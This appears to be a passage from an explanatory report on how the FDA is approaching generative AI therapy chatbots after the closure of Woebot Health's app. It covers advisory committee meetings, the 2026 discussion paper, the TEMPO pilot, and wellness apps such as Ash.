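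Slow recruitment and high costs probably ended the WB001 trial in 2023 and left Woebot Health with an app that earned too little. LLMs then made the app look dated, and the company probably saw no affordable way to get FDA authorization for a generative replacement. Darcy has explained the regulatory problem but said little about income.

### Darcy's next product

Darcy kept the company going after the app closed. Aguilar reported that in July 2025 a team of nine was working on a new product that would avoid the FDA. The company does not appear to have announced what it is.

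Avoiding the FDA is a change of course for Darcy. The early 2023 post on Woebot Health's website argued that LLMs were not ready for mental healthcare, because they made up facts and had told some users that they were bad people. It also argued that regulation lets independent experts weigh a product's benefits against its harms, and that apps with no evidence behind them were damaging trust in the field. The company wrote on its safety page, "We believe in regulation," and added that its compliance team had come from the FDA. But Darcy was already calling for regulators to speed up as the technology did, so her 2025 complaint was not entirely new.

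Other companies also offer generative AI for mental health without calling it treatment. The online therapy company Talkspace launched a chatbot called Tee in June 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported that Talkspace describes Tee as a "safe AI mental health guide" that provides neither therapy nor diagnosis. Darcy's team could avoid paying for a pivotal trial by doing the same, but it could not then claim that its product treats depression, as Woebot Health had hoped to claim about WB001.

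## What the FDA has done about generative AI in mental health

Woebot was still running when the FDA first sought public advice on generative AI. On November 20 and 21, 2024, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whose advice is not binding, discussed generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The committee held its first meeting devoted to mental health a year later.

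Some of the 2024 advice would have mattered to a company planning a generative Woebot. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), members wanted each application to describe the foundation model (the general-purpose AI model underlying the device) and the limits the company had put on the device's inputs and outputs. They also wanted to know how often the device made errors or made up answers, and how severe the errors were. A company that rents its model may not know what data it was trained on, and members thought the company's plan for monitoring the device after sale would matter more in that case.

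They also worried that people would rely too heavily on software that sounds human, and they considered it essential to keep a trained person involved. A therapy chatbot meant to answer at three in the morning can hardly meet that condition. The summary gives no figure for how many conversations to test or how many errors to tolerate.

### The November 2025 meeting on mental health

The committee met again on November 6, 2025, four months after the Woebot app closed. According to the FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the 11 members included three psychiatrists and a psychologist. Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device center, told them that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but no generative AI device for a mental health condition. According to the FDA briefing paper, none of the AI-enabled devices was authorized for any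 mental health use. The agency had authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices that did not use AI.

FDA staff centered the discussion on a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot built on an LLM for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. It talks like a human therapist, and patients use it alone at home. In the staff's example, a doctor prescribes it to a patient with major depression who is tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. WB001 was designed more cautiously, for women to use alongside a clinician's care.

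Members thought the hypothetical chatbot could bring therapy to more people sooner, especially in rural areas, and could spot patients who needed more help. They feared it would miss or misread signs of danger, invent advice, change its behavior over time, or encourage dependence. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to rule out causes such as substance use or a metabolic disorder, and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also mentions a one-tap button that would connect the patient to emergency help. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the premise, asking why people with such a serious diagnosis were refusing standard care.

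Committee members doubted that a waiting list was a good enough control in a trial, since it cannot rule out a placebo effect. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, raised the same problem with the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which had found digital tools for depression effective. Its director, Caroline Pearson, agreed and offered results split by type of control group. The published W-PPMA trial of Woebot also used a waiting list, but the abandoned pivotal trial of WB001 would have met the members' standard because its control was an educational app.

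The committee also wanted few exclusions, so that participants resembled real patients, but WB001's pivotal trial had excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide. Members asked for measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms, a count of the emergencies the chatbot missed, and testing in steps, starting under a clinician's supervision. Orrick adds that companies should study how much use is too much.

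After sale, the company would keep collecting the same kinds of data as in its trials, watch for drift and overuse, and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. The prescriber would see how the patient was using the product. On the label, the company would state that the therapist is not human, who may prescribe the product, what it is for, what happens to the patient's data and how the company tested it. Several committee members wanted the label to name the foundation model too. But Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said people often ignore frequent alerts, and committee member Thomas Maddox argued that regulators might have to restrict what such software may do.

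FDA staff then changed the product step by step. The table draws on the FDA's minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

| Change | Members' main worries | What they would want |
|---|---|---|
| Sold over the counter to adults with a diagnosis | Use by people with severe depression or no diagnosis | Mild cases only; results equal to supervised use; long-term safety data; checks on identity and diagnosis |
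| Diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Missing another illness, misjudging severity, overlooking suicidal thoughts | Close agreement with clinicians; extensive randomized trials; a way to stop or call in a person when unsure |
| Diagnoses and treats several conditions involving sadness | More missed diagnoses; underserved people getting a bot while others get a human | Validated tools for assessment; long-term research; close monitoring in real use |
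| Used by people aged 21 and under | Developing brains, differences in maturity, harm from heavy screen use | Large pediatric trials; a design for each age group; limits on use; continuous oversight by a clinician |

Committee members accepted that each change could widen access. A teenager whose parents oppose therapy, for example, might at least learn some ways to cope. But when FDA staff first asked about prescribing the chatbot to depressed children, the members were silent, Law360 reported. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said the chair, Ami Bhatt. The members later recommended training for prescribers and education for families, and were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter version for minors.

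Small companies at the hearing had complaints similar to Darcy's. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi screens for depression by analyzing people's voices, described long reviews and uncertain payment. Jeffrey Cooper of CooperSoft asked the FDA to state its evidence requirements earlier and more clearly. Bradley Karlin, of a federal health research agency, told the committee that insurers favored FDA-cleared prescription products and did not yet cover standalone conversational products. Authorization would therefore have some commercial value, although Pear had failed despite having it.

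### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, thirteen months after Darcy's interview with STAT, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency says on its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is proposing no policy change, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

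The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each software function on two axes. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the fullest account of the proposal in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

The first axis is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without directing the user to do anything. At the next level, it directs an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care. Above that, it takes actions itself under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone. The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising a patient how to adjust insulin ranks high, although both only provide information.

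The FDA would look at whole chatbot conversations, because a chat that begins with information can drift into giving directions. A reply that tells the user what to do would still count as directive if it added "talk to your doctor." The agency may rate software for patients as riskier than software for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would also count needless alarm as a failure, so a company could not make its chatbot safe by having it tell every user to go to the hospital.

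Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports nothing in the FDA's paper specific to mental health, and neither do Innolitics or Covington. The 2025 committee's advice on depression therefore remains the most detailed public discussion the FDA has held on the subject. Some of the tests the FDA proposes in the paper for all generative devices would still suit a therapy chatbot, including whether the device resists emotional manipulation, avoids coercive language and detects an emergency that develops gradually.

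Suppose a company rebuilt WB001 on an LLM, again as a prescription product. The FDA has not placed such a product on its axes, but three of the product's functions might rank as follows.

| Function | Independence | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what CBT is | Low: gives information | Limited |
| Guiding a woman through an exercise on the thought that she is a bad mother | Middle: directs what she does next | Moderate: could deepen her guilt or delay better care |
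| Responding to a hint that she might hurt herself or her baby | Middle to high: decides whether to send her for urgent help | Severe |

The third function would probably determine how much evidence the whole product needed. A clinician might see the woman every few weeks, but nobody would approve each reply before she read it. The company could filter out worrying messages so that the LLM doesn't write the most dangerous replies, as Woebot Health did in its 2023 trial. That lowers the risk only if the filter detects those messages, and a new mother may hint at worrying thoughts very indirectly.

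### Evidence and monitoring

The FDA is considering a competence test modeled on how the medical profession assesses doctors. The company would first run large numbers of simulated cases through the finished product, with its prompts and filters in place. Ten groups of tests would cover safety, clinical skill, consistency, performance across patient groups and planning, the last only for software that carries out tasks. The graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. In Woebot's generative trial, members of the study team graded the replies.

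The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five ways to do this, in rising order of rigor:

- running the device on past patients' messages;
- running it alongside real care with its output hidden;
- having actors play patients;
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases;
- conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial.

The agency suggests that some devices could skip the last of these, but the rebuilt WB001 probably could not. Tests with actors can show whether a chatbot responds safely to a depressed mother, but not whether using it for eight weeks relieves depression. The special controls for the psychiatric category still require clinical data.

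Companies might save more if the FDA accepted greater uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, another idea in the paper. The company would repeat the original tests at intervals and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. The FDA also asks how companies should detect changes that an outside developer makes to a foundation model. It suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, including commitments to give notice of updates, for device companies to cite in their applications. The agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this.

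### Disagreement in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Companies and consumer advocates disagree most sharply about how much a company should prove before selling a device. Innolitics, which planned to file a comment, argues that a trial before sale tests one version of a product months before launch and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from the change. At the 2025 hearing, however, Abrams had argued that the FDA too often authorized products first and looked for problems later, and that companies could then use the authorization to defend themselves when patients were harmed.

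For therapy chatbots, Abrams has the stronger argument on rare, severe harms. A company can read its chatbot's replies and notice them getting worse, but it is much less likely to learn what happened to a patient who stopped replying. Monitoring is a better substitute for running a new trial each time the model changes, since no small company could afford all those trials.

They also disagree about which products the FDA should cover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA not to apply them to software that is not legally a device. MedTech Dive reported that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

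The telehealth lobbying group ATA Action wants manufacturers to be accountable for their devices, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). The FDA had left responsibility more open, asking how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide the work of monitoring. ATA Action also supports change control plans, which let a company make certain updates without a new application because the FDA has approved them in advance.

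### The TEMPO pilot

While it gathers opinions, the FDA is already letting a few companies treat patients with unauthorized devices through its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which opened to companies on January 2, 2026. TEMPO, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, is tied to ACCESS, a new Medicare program that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions.

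To qualify, a company must have a US entity and a finished device that the FDA has not yet authorized for the purpose. Patients must use the device as part of outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician, and it must not pose a potential for serious risk. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine, including behavioral health.

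A company in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale. The exemption covers only patients treated under ACCESS. The company must collect data on how those patients fare, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization eventually. Patients must give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. The pandemic policy was much broader and had looser conditions.

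The FDA (2026) announced the first participant on July 22, and three more had joined by August 21. Two of the four work in mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. SonderMind is developing an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic's product, Unpacked, is closer to what Darcy's company had explored, because an AI voice agent delivers the CBT. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes Unpacked as apparently the first generative device to do substantial clinical work in the US under such an arrangement.

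WB001 would have met most of these conditions, but few new mothers are on Medicare, so the pilot would have brought Woebot Health few patients. Woebot for Mood & Anxiety would have been a better candidate.

### Authorized devices by late 2026

Participating in TEMPO does not give a product FDA authorization. By September 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026). That source is a page on an app maker's website, last checked on September 29. No company appears to have announced such an authorization between then and early December.

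The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. Its voice agent talks with patients, but a fixed protocol governs the clinical part. MedTech Dive overlooked UpDoc when it made the broader claim in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA also still clears mental health software of the older kind. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription product without conversational AI, for some symptoms of schizophrenia.

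### Ash and the wellness label

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health use one that the FDA has never reviewed. Some of these chatbots are general assistants, and others are built for such conversations, such as Ash, Slingshot AI's generative app for stress, relationships and other daily struggles. Slingshot describes Ash as a wellbeing product and says on its website that the app is not designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders and is not for emergencies.

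Derrick Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot, defended this position at the 2025 hearing. He argued that people with unmet needs were already turning to generative AI, and that a well-designed app could help them at low risk under the FDA's existing wellness policy. Ash repeatedly tells users that it is an AI and not a therapist, encourages them to take breaks, and directs them to human crisis services when a message suggests danger. In one of Slingshot's examples, a user who has just lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. Ash asks about the user's safety, while a general chatbot names the building. Slingshot also reported that 72 percent of users in a ten-week study became less lonely, but its slides don't mention a control group.

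*Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* rejects the idea that any help is better than none. Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that wellness and treatment overlap, and that a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports, based on research into how people use chatbots, that people regularly use LLMs as mental health tools whatever the makers intend.

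Slingshot's own examples support the critics. In another one, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks for advice about washing their hands on a trip. Ash responds cautiously, but the company evidently expects people with psychiatric disorders to use a product that it says is not for treating them. A disclaimer can correct these users' expectations, but they may still use the product.

Hull's argument is stronger as a comparison between apps like Ash and general chatbots. If the FDA required a pivotal trial for every app like Ash, small companies might withdraw them, and many users would go to general chatbots with fewer safeguards. But under the present arrangement, a company that runs trials and seeks authorization has to compete with companies that do neither. The FDA did not settle the matter in its discussion paper because, as Covington points out, the agency did not explain which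 generative functions are devices.

### The gaps Darcy named

The FDA has partly answered Darcy's complaint that developers did not know how to test an LLM product. Developers can now read which abilities the agency might test, what kinds of study it might accept and what its advisers want from a depression trial. None of this is binding, and developers still do not know what error rate is acceptable or how much evidence a given level of risk requires. Formal guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later.

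The FDA has done less about the cost. TEMPO allows roughly ten mental health companies to treat Medicare patients before they have authorization, which may bring in some income while they gather evidence. Everyone else must still pay for a trial before making any treatment claim. Moving some of that burden to after a product goes on sale is still only a question in the discussion paper.

The FDA also has not decided what a company should do when a model it relies on from another developer changes or becomes unavailable. Change control plans can cover updates that a company foresees, but a developer can withdraw a model for reasons of its own, as OpenAI did with the model used in Woebot's generative AI trial.
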